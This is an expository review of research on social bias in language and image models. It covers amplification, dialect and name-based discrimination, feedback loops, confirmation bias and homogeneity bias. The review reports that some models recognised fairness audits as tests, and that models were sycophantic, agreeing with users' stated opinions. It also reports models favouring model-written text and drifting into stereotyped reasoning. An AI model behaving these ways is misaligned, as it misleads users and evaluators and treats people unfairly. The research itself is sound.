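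These models are now several generations old, but the result shows that counting the characters from each group is not enough to detect bias. A model could include Latino characters at exactly their share of the population and still make nearly all of them struggling students. The study compared the stories with the American population, so it can't show whether the models exaggerated an imbalance in their training text or reproduced it.

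The best evidence against amplification comes from older image models. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared pictures made by Stable Diffusion with the captioned pictures it had learned from. For each of 62 occupations, they calculated

amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T is the percentage in the training pictures. In their example, 25% of the training pictures of engineers showed women, but only 10% of the generated ones did, an apparent amplification of 40 − 25 = 15 points.

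The comparison was misleading because people tend to mention gender in a caption when it is unexpected. Captions stated the gender of 68% of female mechanics and 30% of male ones. The prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", never mentioned gender. Among training pictures of engineers whose captions also omitted gender, 10% showed women, the same share as in the output.

| Basis of comparison | Average amplification, in points |
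|---|---|
| All training captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Only captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Only similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure understates amplification, because a caption such as "female mechanic" specifies the gender. For captions without gender words, amplification was 2.05 points. Seshadri and colleagues also left out occupations in which the majority gender changed between the training pictures and the output.

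The model therefore mostly reproduced what it had learned from captions like the prompt. A user who types "engineer" still gets 10% women, even though 25% of the engineers in the training pictures were women. The finding changes the explanation for the gap and the likely remedy, which might be to rewrite captions to resemble what users type.

### What a fair comparison requires

Researchers need access to a model's training data to show that it amplifies bias, and real-world statistics can't replace that data. Thaler and colleagues found that women appeared less often in most occupations in Dolma than in American labour statistics, so a model that matched Dolma exactly would appear to amplify bias when compared with those statistics. Most companies don't release their data, which is why Marin-Llobet and colleagues call for them to disclose their sources and give researchers access to versions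 of a model from each training stage.

A fair comparison of training data and output also requires training examples that resemble the prompts, and researchers must measure the data and the output in the same way. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, trained image models that take no prompt, which removes the need to match captions to prompts. They used one classifier to label both real and generated pictures. Between the real and generated pictures, the share with a given attribute changed by less than 1 percentage point on average for clear-cut attributes, and by 3 to 5 points for attributes that vary by degree. Many pictures lie close to the classifier's dividing line for attributes that vary by degree, so a slight change moves many of them across it.

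Differences in how sources categorize people can also distort a comparison. Van der Linden and colleagues report that the share of White workers was about 31 points lower in the models' output than in official statistics. Those statistics count Hispanic people of any race, so many workers appear as both White and Hispanic, while the models gave almost every worker a single label. Part of the gap therefore comes from this difference in labeling. Gemini's labeling of housekeepers as Hispanic 99.9% of the time is harder to explain this way.

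Researchers should sample at a temperature of 1 without top-p, or read the model's probabilities directly. Otherwise they can't separate what the model learned from the effect of the procedure that chose the words.

### Evidence from text models

Few studies of language models come close to meeting these conditions. Thaler and colleagues compared the Dolma dataset with the output of OLMo 7B, a model trained on it. Before post-training, the model's output closely followed the data but was somewhat more unequal. In construction jobs, the average distance from an even split between men and women was 37 points in the data and 43 in the output. In computing jobs, it was 32 in the data and 37 in the output.

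Increases of this size could come from how the researchers compared the output with the training text. The prompts were short openings such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]", and the researchers didn't look for training text that resembled these prompts. Writers also specify "female engineer" more often than "male engineer", which could create the same illusion as in the image study. The researchers counted gendered words in the training text but discarded any output that mentioned both genders, which can make the output look more one-sided.

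After post-training, the direction changed, and the final model showed women more often than the data did in most occupations. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) found the same direction of change in OLMo 3, a later model. The researchers asked for stories about workers in 15 occupations without stating a gender. After supervised fine-tuning, the odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times those of the pretrained model, which would turn an even split into 70% women. By the end of post-training, the odds had risen to 3.14 times those of the pretrained model, though carpenters and mechanics were still nearly always men.

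The fine-tuning data doesn't obviously explain the increase. It contained only 7.7% more words for women than for men, and most of its mentions of the 15 occupations were linked to men. If the model had mirrored or amplified those mentions, it should have moved towards men.

Part of the change may come from the prompts, because the pretrained model continued a first-person description while the later versions followed an instruction to write a story. The researchers also counted words across the whole fine-tuning collection, which covers many kinds of task. Women may be far more common among the invented characters in its stories than in the collection as a whole, so counting those characters would be a fairer test of whether the model copied its data.

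## What bias appears once a model is in use?

Researchers wrote most of the prompts in the tests described so far. After release, a model processes text from the general public, is often used for tasks it wasn't tested on, and produces answers that people act on. A model that did well in testing can therefore still produce unfair results.

Some of this unfairness exists before release, hidden in an average. Suppose that a customer service model answers 95% of questions correctly in standard English and 80% in a certain dialect. If 2% of the test questions are in the dialect, the model scores

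0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.80 = 0.947

or 94.7%. In a district where 30% of questions are in the dialect, its accuracy falls to 90.5%. The model hasn't changed. It gets one dialect question in five wrong, as it did in the test, but many more people now ask such questions. A separate score for each dialect would have revealed the problem.

### Worse answers for some ways of writing

*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) found that Amazon's shopping chatbot, Rufus, gave lower-quality answers to prompts in minority dialects of English, and that typing errors made the difference worse. This is a quality-of-service harm, meaning that a product works less well for some of its users, even if it makes no decision about them.

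Yang found that language models perform worse on texts in other dialects than on matching texts in standard English, even though they recognise that the two versions have the same meaning. Misunderstanding of the dialect may therefore not be the cause of the worse performance.

Phrasing can affect a model's replies even when everyone writes standard English. *It's How You Ask* (Field, 2026) studied requests for workplace documents that were phrased with hedges, tag questions (such as "isn't it?") and collective wording, all of which women use more often on average. Four models responded to these prompts with shorter, less sophisticated and less formal text. The effect remained after Field controlled for the prompt's complexity and for stylistic features carrying over into the reply. Someone who asks tentatively for a formal letter still needs a formal letter, though a casual reply may suit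 a casual request.

Names at the end of the prompt had no consistent effect, so a matched-pair test that changed only the name would have missed the problem.

### Judgements about a writer's dialect

A model that an organisation uses to assess applicants or tenants can rate the writer as well as the text. Researchers test for this with a written version of the matched guise technique, a method from the 1960s in which people rate recordings of a speaker saying the same phrase in different accents. The written version compares sentences that mean roughly the same thing, such as "She be working late" in African American English and "She usually works late".

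Hofmann and colleagues published the best-known study of this kind in *Nature* in 2024. As Marin-Llobet and colleagues recount, several widely used models in the study were more likely to assign speakers of African American English to lower-status jobs, convict them of crimes and sentence them to death than speakers who said the same thing in standard English. Yet the models described African Americans positively when asked about them directly. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), this contrast was especially large in models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

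Those models are now several generations old, and the decisions were hypothetical, so the study is better evidence of what the models associated with the dialect than of what would happen in a court. It also shows that asking a model for its opinion of a group is a poor test of how it will treat members of that group.

Many people associate African American English with Black speakers and also look down on it, so comparing it with standard English can't separate the effect of race from that of prestige. Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University in Canada added two Nigerian varieties, the formal Nigerian Standard English and the less prestigious Nigerian Pidgin, in a study that won a best paper award in October 2026. If a model judged writers of both varieties harshly, race or nationality would be a likely explanation. If it did so only for writers of Pidgin, prestige would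 be likelier.

Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) reports Abdullah and Orji's finding that models can associate different dialects with different stereotypes. They wrote 260 groups of sentences, each expressing one meaning in all four dialects. Ten models with downloadable weights then assessed the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate, producing more than half a million scores. The scores measured how strongly each model linked the writer with favourable words such as "reliable" and "trustworthy", or unfavourable ones such as "shady" and "unstable".

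In an interview with Smith (2026), *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, Abdullah explains that this bias lies in the probabilities a model assigns to words, so ordinary tests of its finished text will not catch it. Measuring these probabilities is a sensitive test, but a difference in the probability of "reliable" does not by itself show that a different tenant would get the flat. Orji argues that any difference must come from the dialect, because the meaning is the same. But a model may be reacting partly to unfamiliar spelling and grammar, not only to the people it associates with them.

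*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found that every model tested linked speakers of dialects such as Bavarian with negative adjectives, and that this bias carried over into the models' decisions. Telling a model that a person spoke a dialect increased the bias more than showing it text in that dialect. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) likewise found more bias against African American English when the researchers labelled the dialects.

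Hofmann and colleagues named a race in their 2024 study, while the later studies named a dialect, which may explain why the results seem to contradict each other. Developers may have trained their models to describe racial groups favorably without doing the same for speakers of Bavarian.

The 2026 study also found that bias was worse when a model was shown two tweets side by side with the same intent, one in each dialect. Extra training reduced the bias for some traits when the model assessed tweets one at a time, but not consistently when it compared them directly. A developer who tests a model on one job application at a time could therefore miss a bias that appears when an employer asks it to rank applicants.

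### Names in hiring, lending and medical triage

Economists have long sent employers matching applications under different names, and researchers now give such applications to language models. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, created pairs of candidates for about 6,000 real American job postings. The candidates in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Fourteen models then decided whether each candidate should get a phone interview.

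GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, chose only the White candidate in 953 of the 24,024 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. The gap in favour of White names was therefore

(953 − 443) / 24,024 ≈ 0.021

or 2.1 percentage points, slightly more than the 1.6 points in a field experiment with large American employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear difference. Most of the later models also favoured women. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, had no clear gap by race or gender.

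Gao and colleagues think that changes in post-training explain the reversal. That would fit the results for the OLMo models, which wrote about women more often after post-training. But the comparison includes only one older model, so it is weak evidence of how other models from 2023 would have behaved.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on job applications, credit files and emergency patients. The models rated people one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions about them, and ranked them four at a time. Only the names differed between groups. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests.

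The hiring results were precise enough to rule out a ranking penalty against Black applicants as large as the biggest one in an earlier study of charitable aid. The lending and triage results were too imprecise to rule out a penalty of that size. The study also used only 12 basic profiles in each area.

The order in which applicants were listed affected their ranking at least as much as their names appeared to. The person listed first gained 0.11 places on average in a ranking of four. If an employer always lists applicants alphabetically, this small advantage will always go to people whose surnames come early in the alphabet, and surnames are not evenly spread across ethnic groups.

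The models also recognised obvious tests. When four applications were identical except for the names, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked later what the request was for, they called it a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. They gave equal ranks just as reliably when only a hobby differed, so the ties don't prove that they were hiding a preference. But such a test shows little about how a model would rank real applicants, who are never identical. When Vohra and Ravikiran also varied the applicants' qualifications, the models mentioned a fairness test in only 2% of cases.

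A real job application reveals more about a person than their name. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, keeping the work history, education and skills the same across versions. They varied the names, pronouns, memberships and stereotyped descriptions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Five models, including the older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, estimated a salary for each version twice, once acting as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior one.

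Every model gave the male versions higher average estimates in both roles, by between 1.0% and 2.8%. To find the cause, the team gave the male and female versions of 300 résumés identical descriptions. With these, a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate for three of the four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but for only one of the four acting as a senior recruiter. Stereotypically male descriptions raised it for all four models in both roles.

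Hiding applicants' names would therefore leave much of this gap in place. The researchers had assigned the word "decisive" by gender, so in this study it wasn't useful information about a candidate, though an employer might think it was.

Tests of a model on different tasks can show opposite biases toward the same group. Vohra and Ravikiran cite a 2024 study in which models favoured some groups when comparing job candidates but penalised them when setting salaries. If a company tests only a model's interview decisions, it may miss bias in the salaries the model suggests.

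Keita and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which simple instructions against bias failed once researchers added realistic context to a hiring task. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

### People who adopt a model's preferences

Many organisations leave the final decision to a person, who is supposed to catch the model's mistakes. Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested this in 2025 by giving people a language model's recommendations while they made hiring decisions. According to Marin-Llobet and colleagues, participants followed the model's racial preferences almost exactly when its bias was moderate, and resisted only when it was extreme. They followed the model whichever group it favoured, so their own prejudices cannot be the main explanation.

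A moderate bias is hard to notice in single decisions and becomes clear only when someone counts the results of many. If a model recommends the White candidate in 60 of 100 pairs of equally qualified people, each recommendation can look reasonable by itself. A recruiter who reviews ten pairs would see about six such recommendations on average, but choosing at random would produce six or more 38% of the time.

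Showing people the training data may not help them notice bias. Researchers at Penn State and Oregon State University ran three experiments with 769 participants, using prototypes of a system that recognises emotions in faces. In some versions, the happy faces in the training data were white and the sad ones were Black. Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* reports that most participants noticed no bias. They were more likely to notice it when the system made more mistakes on Black faces. Black participants were also more likely to notice a problem, mainly when the training data showed their own group as unhappy.

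The experiments used a face classifier, so they are only indirect evidence about language models. The problem is probably harder with a language model, though, because its training text is far too large for a user to inspect.

*LLM Bias*, a British government guide, warns that people may accept biased recommendations because automated systems seem objective. The guide gives no data for this. People in the hiring experiment did follow biased recommendations, but the experiment doesn't show that they did so because they thought the model was objective.

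### A preference for text written by models

Job applicants use language models too, which can affect how an employer's model assesses them. Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Laurito, Davis and colleagues in which language models preferred material written by language models to material written by people. They also cite a 2024 study in which models rated their own writing above that of other models. Human judges considered the texts equally good, which suggests the models weren't just recognising better writing.

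An applicant who writes a cover letter without a chatbot could therefore lose to an equally qualified applicant who used one. This would most hurt people who can't afford the best models or whose language those models handle badly.

Preference training could cause this preference even if the training text doesn't. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models favour features such as jargon and vagueness more than people do. If preference training makes these features more common in a model's answers, it may also lead the model to rate other texts higher for having them. Comparing human and model texts with the same length, format and vocabulary would help test this explanation.

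### Feedback loops between output and training data

Developers collect new training text from a web that now contains a lot of model output, so a model's bias can return in the data for its successors. Suppose that 60% of human-written stories about engineers are about men, and that a model learns this share exactly. At a temperature of 0.5, the model writes about men 69.2% of the time. If the next corpus is 70% human text and 30% model text, the share of stories about men becomes

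0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 69.2% ≈ 62.8%

The next model learns from this corpus and writes about men 74.0% of the time, which raises the share in the following corpus to 64.2%. The increases get smaller each round, and the share settles near 65.5% because each new corpus still contains 70% human text, in which the share remains 60%. With more model text, it settles at a higher level.

| Model text in each new corpus | Men in the corpus, after many rounds | Men in the model's output, after many rounds |
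|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61.1% | 71.2% |
| 30% | 65.5% | 78.2% |
| 50% | 75.0% | 90.0% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The result depends on the temperature as well as the amount of model text in the corpus. With 30% model text and a temperature of 0.7, the corpus would settle at about 62%. At a temperature of 1, the model would reproduce the share it had learned, so the corpus would stay at 60% apart from chance variation.

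The example also assumes that people's writing doesn't change. If human writers gradually copied the proportion of men in each new corpus, that proportion would keep rising towards 100%. Post-training could instead lower the proportion in the corpus, which would fall to 54% if the model's output were kept at 40% men.

*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) gives a general limit on this process. Suppose that each round adds m examples from people and k from the model, and that training never makes a model's bias exceed the bias in its data by more than δ. The total increase in bias is then at most

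δ × (m + k) / m

In the example with 30% model text, the model's output ends up 12.8 points above the corpus it learned from. Its rise above the original 60% therefore has a limit of 12.8 × 100 / 70, or about 18 points. This limit grows rapidly as human text becomes scarce. If a model reproduces its data exactly, δ is zero and the loop adds no bias.

Laboratory experiments show that the outcome also depends on how the model generates text. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, researchers trained the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B on 27,752 human-written biographies. They then trained it for five rounds on biographies it had generated, with a new set replacing the old one each round. After each round, they compared how often the model recognised women's and men's professions.

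When each generated biography began with the first 30 tokens of a real one, the summary score for this gender gap rose from 13.2 to 19.4. When the model instead saw three real biographies as examples before writing, the score rose to 18.8 in the second round and then fell to 13.5. The fall may not mean that the model had become fairer, because by then it scored no better than guessing on a general knowledge test. The model's stereotype score on CrowS-Pairs showed no steady trend under either method.

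This experiment used far more model-generated text than the worked example, and a much smaller model than commercial chatbots use. It shows that a loop can increase bias under these conditions, but not how quickly that happens on the real web.

Evidence from outside the laboratory covers only parts of the loop. Machine-written text seems to reach training corpora, as readers who examined C4 for Deas and colleagues found. According to *Data Feedback Loops*, Google researchers began watermarking the output of a translation model because they worried about training it on its own online translations. It is much harder to trace a single bias from a released model into a later corpus and then into the next model, because most companies keep their training data secret.

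Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that bias compounds with each generation of models, because people act on biased output and the results of their decisions become new training data. The hiring audit by Gao and colleagues is evidence against this as a general rule, since none of the later models shared GPT-3.5 Turbo's preference for White and male names.

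## Can a language model have confirmation bias?

Chapman University's guide calls it confirmation bias when a hiring system keeps choosing the kind of person it chose before, but psychologists use the term more narrowly.

### Wason's number rule

Nickerson's research review *Confirmation Bias* (1998) defines the term as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour an existing belief or hypothesis. The term usually refers to something people do unwittingly, so it doesn't cover a lawyer who argues one side as part of the job. It doesn't require a motive either, since people also treat evidence selectively when they have no stake in the answer.

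The standard example is a game that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. He told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule and asked them to find it by proposing other triples. He then told them whether each triple fit. Someone who guesses "even numbers rising by two" will often try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24. These all fit, but the real rule was only that the numbers increase. Trying 1, 2, 3 would have exposed the mistake.

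A result helps to decide between a guess and a rival only if the two make it differently probable:

likelihood ratio = P(result if the guess is right) / P(result if the rival is right)

The answer for 8, 10, 12 is yes under both rules, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the answer doesn't help the player decide which rule is right.

Six of Wason's 29 participants announced the correct rule at the first attempt. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that these six had proposed 1.79 triples that contradicted their current guess for every one that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for the other participants.

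There are two objections to this measure. In a 1962 reply recounted by Nickerson, Wetherick argued that a test doesn't reveal why someone chose it. A person who tries 3, 5, 7 may be looking for support for "numbers rising by two" or trying to rule out "even numbers". Later researchers added that a triple fitting the guess can also refute it, if the real rule is narrower.

### Chapman's hiring example

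Chapman University's example of confirmation bias is a hiring algorithm that favours men because most successful candidates in the past were men. This is historical bias rather than confirmation bias, because the algorithm has no opinion to protect and doesn't choose which records it learns from.

Ordinary training also doesn't discount contrary evidence. With the usual loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the recorded outcome, each record shifts the model's score in proportion to 1 − p. A success the model rated 20% likely therefore shifts the score four times as much as one it rated 80% likely. A surprising record of a successful woman has more effect than an expected record, but there are too few such surprising records to outweigh the rest.

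Training the algorithm on records in which women and men succeeded equally often would remove the pattern it learned, but would not correct confirmation bias, which is a bias in how a learner chooses and weighs evidence.

### Language models playing Wason's game

Jhaveri and colleagues gave a version of the game to eleven model set-ups from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some set-ups were the same model with reasoning switched on or off. Each game began with a triple that fitted four possible rules. For example, −9, 55, −71 fits "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of 3". The model stated a guess, proposed a triple and received a yes or no, for up to 45 turns. Because the model had to state its guess each time, the researchers could use a program to check whether the triple fitted that guess.

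Every set-up proposed more triples that fitted its guess than triples that contradicted it. The ratio of contradicting to fitting triples ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, and the set-ups found the rule in 6% to 73% of 80 games. Set-ups with higher ratios tended to succeed more often, but the ratio only partly explained their success. Switching on reasoning in Qwen3-32B raised its success rate from 33% to 41%, even though its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

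Instructions that psychologists had developed for people helped some of the models. One instruction was to pick a property of the model's last triple and propose a triple with the opposite property. The other was to look for two complementary rules at once. These prompts raised the average success rate from 42% to 56% among the six set-ups that reasoned before answering, but the two-rule prompt lowered it from 19% to 13% among the five that did not.

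Most of the hidden rules were broad, which made testing examples that fit the current hypothesis a poor strategy. This strategy would work better for narrow rules, so a low ratio is not in itself a mistake.

The game doesn't involve social groups, but the habit could matter when a model investigates people. A model that looked for benefit fraud mainly among people it already suspected would produce a skewed record of who commits it, much as heavier policing of some neighbourhoods skews crime records.

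### Annotators who see a suggested label

Some projects have a language model propose labels, which people then check. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how this affects the labels, using 410 annotators in total. The main experiment used 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Five people judged which of 20 labels applied to each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

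Without suggestions, the majority chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had proposed. When other annotators saw GPT-4's proposals, the figure rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. One version of the screen identified the suggestions as coming from an AI. The majority applied the label "basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts without suggestions and to 19 when annotators saw the suggestions as text.

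The researchers then graded GPT-4 against both sets of labels using the F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that were correct with the share of the correct labels it found. A perfect match scores 1. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones, although its answers were the same both times.

Anchoring is the tendency to favour the first option one sees. It becomes confirmation bias if annotators then read the excerpt for signs that the suggestion is right. The experiment can't show whether annotators were biased in this way or whether GPT-4 pointed out things they had missed. Unassisted annotators agreed with one another only weakly or moderately, so their majority view is not a reliable guide to the right answer. Haste is an unlikely explanation, because assisted annotators spent at least as long on each excerpt, though they also had an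 extra question to answer.

Everyone who labels an excerpt sees the same suggestion. If the model making the suggestions is biased against a dialect or a group, the annotators can come to share that bias, and a majority vote won't remove it. Measuring agreement won't reveal the problem either. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five annotators chose rose from 8% to between 28% and 38%, so the labels would look more reliable.

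One safeguard is to let people judge first. Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026), in *WhoSaidIt*, did this when they labelled sentences for the speaker's gender, age and other traits. They used a model's disagreements mainly to decide which sentences needed a second look.

### Reasoning that strengthens the first answer

A model that reasons before answering often begins with a tentative view, and its later reasoning may defend that view instead of testing it. A single answer can't show this, because the first view may have been right. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) therefore looks for a pattern across many questions.

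Their test rests on a property of rational belief. If people could predict that they would be more confident after thinking, they should be more confident already. Across many questions, the opening belief should therefore not predict the direction of the change. The score, M, is the slope in

change in belief = M × opening belief + constant + error

A positive M means beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already leaned. If M is 0.1 and the constant is −0.05, a belief that starts at 80% rises to 83% on average, and one that starts at 20% falls to 17%.

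He and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on forecasting questions, opinions from a Reddit debating forum and decisions about whether a conference should accept a paper. GPT-4o read each stage of the reasoning and estimated how strongly it supported the claim. With step-by-step reasoning, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. These figures are for a single step of reasoning, so the shifts can add up. Across the experiments, a prompt that encouraged critical thinking hardly changed average M (0.072, compared with 0.075 with no special prompt).

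Random errors in GPT-4o's readings are unlikely to explain a positive score. If GPT-4o happens to read an opening belief as too high, its next reading will tend to be lower, which reduces the score. A better alternative to confirmation bias is that the model starts cautiously. It may write "perhaps" at first and become more definite as it sets out what it already knew, without ignoring any evidence. If so, its forecasts should improve as it reasons. But the set-ups with scores furthest from zero tended to produce worse forecasts, which counts against this explanation without ruling it out.

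Reasoning can also go wrong when a model abandons a correct first answer. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (Luo, Maab and colleagues, 2025) uses BBQ, a test in which many questions lack the information needed to answer them. In the paper's main example, a small model based on DeepSeek-R1 first decides, correctly, that the answer is unknown. It then brings in assumptions about age and technology, and ends with a stereotyped answer.

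In an analysis of 300 wrong answers, annotators found that 85% relied on a repeated stereotype. The analysis doesn't show how often stereotypes appear in reasoning that leads to correct answers. Switching off reasoning in two reasoning models lowered average accuracy by more than 10 percentage points.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the opinion its user has stated. This is not quite the confirmation bias that Wason studied, because the favored belief is the user's, but it can have the same effect on the conversation.

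Some movement towards the user is reasonable, because people often know something about what they ask. Suppose that a model gives answer A a probability of 10% and answer B 90%, and that its user, who is right 70% of the time on such questions, chooses A. The odds on A become

(10 / 90) × (70 / 30) ≈ 0.26

which is a probability of about 21%. The model should become less sure of B but still answer B. If it switches to A, it has given the user's opinion too much weight. A matched-pair test can detect this by changing only which answer the user favours.

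He et al. suggest using their score to study sycophancy, but their experiments did not include users with opinions. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) found a related tendency in ChatGPT-4o and Qwen, which followed what other people did even when the reports of that behaviour clearly did not indicate what those people preferred. This is evidence that the models gave too much weight to a crowd. A model might treat its own user differently, particularly if preference training has rewarded flattery.

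A sycophantic model also reinforces the user's own confirmation bias. Suppose it agrees with 95% of correct opinions and 80% of incorrect ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.2, so a user who was 50% sure should be only 54% sure after the model agrees. A user who takes the reply as an independent opinion will become far more confident than that. If the opinion concerns an ethnic group or a job applicant, the user may then act on it.

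### How a model's own choices can create a bias

A model that repeatedly selects people partly chooses its own evidence, because it gets feedback only on those it selects. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, using a hiring game that psychologists had designed for people. In each of 40 rounds, the model fills a job in an imaginary city by choosing among four applicants, one each from the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki groups, and is then told whether the hire succeeded. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the model isn't told this.

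The jobs are of four types, represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors. The researchers measured how far each group ended up in its own type of job:

stratification = 2 − average over groups of (−Σ p log₂ p)

Here p is the share of a group's hires in each job type. The result is 0 if every group is spread evenly across job types and 2 if each group does only one type of job. Random hiring gives about 0.25, because 40 hires are too few to even out by chance. People scored 0.84 and the leading models of 2025 averaged 1.39, with OpenAI's o3 at 1.83. Newer and larger models stratified more, although they did better on BBQ.

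Most models gave the groups different jobs in each game, so the invented names can't explain much of the result. Claude Sonnet 4 is a partial exception. When it answered without reasoning first, it scored 1.79 but assigned the groups more consistently from one game to the next, so the names or their order may have influenced it.

Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2021), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result from Locally Adaptive Exploration*, show how such a result can arise in a learner with no initial preference. The learner estimates each group's success rate as

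(successes + 1) / (successes + failures + 2)

so it begins at 50% for all four. In each round it draws a plausible success rate for each group, given what it has seen, and hires from the group with the highest draw. Suppose that it happens to choose a Tufa first and the hire succeeds. The estimate for the Tufa rises to 67%, while the others stay at 50%. The Tufa are now likelier to be chosen again, and each success makes them likelier still.

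| Tufa successes in a row | Estimate for the Tufa | Estimate for each other group | Chance that the next hire is a Tufa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 67% | 50% | 40% |
| 2 | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 86% | 50% | 67% |
| 8 | 90% | 50% | 75% |

After eight successes, the learner is right about the Tufa but badly wrong about the other groups. But if the first hire had been a Weki who failed, the estimate for the Weki would have dropped to 33% and their chance of the next job to 10%, leaving them few opportunities to correct the impression. When the same process runs separately for doctors and janitors, different groups can get stuck in different jobs.

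Language models may not choose in this way, but the results fit the explanation. When Wu and colleagues cut the success rate to 10%, early choices rarely succeeded, and the models generally tried more groups and stratified less.

When all groups are equally good, an employer loses nothing by sticking with a group that succeeds, but this can shut other applicants out of whole professions. In another version of the game, the groups' success rates for a given type of job ranged from 75% to 90%. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the best group only 26.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Doubling the game to 80 rounds did not help, so here the models' early choices had also left them with a poor understanding of how the groups really differed.

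### Does behaviour alone justify the term?

One argument for applying the term to language models is that psychologists also infer the bias from behaviour. Wason counted the triples people proposed, and Nickerson's definition requires neither a motive nor awareness. Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe models in terms of human bias because models make the same kinds of error on classic psychological tasks. The term can also be useful for prediction. It led Jhaveri and colleagues to try remedies designed for people, and some worked.

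Yechiam and Tarabeih argue that a model can reproduce biased behaviour because its training text describes people behaving that way, even when the text calls the behaviour a mistake. Scientific papers about a bias could therefore help to produce it in models. If so, a model that proposes 8, 10, 12 may be repeating a familiar account of Wason's game, without favouring any guess of its own. He et al. also say that they use "belief" loosely, to mean what a model's text expresses.

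Copying explains the hiring game less well, since no training text describes how Tufas perform as doctors, and the models stratified more than people do. But the game is also a doubtful example of confirmation bias. The learner that Bai and colleagues describe weighs every result correctly and still forms false impressions, because its goal is to make successful hires rather than to find out which groups are good. Wason's participants were only trying to find the rule, and the tests they chose made that harder.

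The term therefore fits the number game better. Jhaveri and colleagues also found some evidence that the models were doing more there than copying a familiar story. They used only number games to train models to test their guesses in the way the helpful prompts had encouraged. The models also improved on the Blicket test, a different puzzle about which objects set off a machine. This improvement is easier to explain as a change in a general habit of testing guesses than as a change in how the models continue one well-known story.

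## Do language models portray some groups as more alike than others?

Chapman University's guide borrows a second term from psychology, out-group homogeneity bias, which is people's tendency to see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own. For example, a supporter of one political party may know that its members include farmers, teachers and shopkeepers, yet picture everyone in the rival party as the same kind of person.

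### Out-group homogeneity and social status

Psychologists described the effect in 1980 and later found it for gender, age, race, political views and students' choice of subject. But *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous* (Lee, Montgomery and Lai, 2024) describes other studies in which members of low-status groups saw their own group as the more uniform one. On this rival account, people see members of low-status groups as more alike, whichever group they themselves belong to.

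We can test the two accounts against each other only with women's judgements, because for men, women are both the other group and the one with less power. Women should see men as more alike if the effect comes from being an outsider, and women as more alike if it comes from having lower status.

Lee and colleagues cite experiments in which seeing a group as more varied made people less prejudiced and less likely to discriminate against it.

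### What the term can mean for a language model

A language model belongs to no group, so it has no out-group. Researchers instead use the term "homogeneity bias" when a model describes members of some groups as more alike than members of others. Researchers can't tell from a model's output which account of human perception is right, because if White men wrote much of the training text, both accounts predict that the text will make women and minorities look more alike.

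Chapman's example is face recognition software that confuses members of minority groups with one another. A language model can tell two characters apart and still give them the same life story. Too few examples may contribute to both problems, but fixing one would not fix the other.

Researchers also need a standard for how varied a description should be. For surveys, they can compare a model's simulated answers with those of real group members. Nobody knows how varied invented stories should be, so studies of them compare a model's stories about different groups. A model can also make every group more uniform than it really is, which researchers call flattening. Flattening counts as homogeneity bias only if some groups lose more variety than others.

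### Two measures of variety

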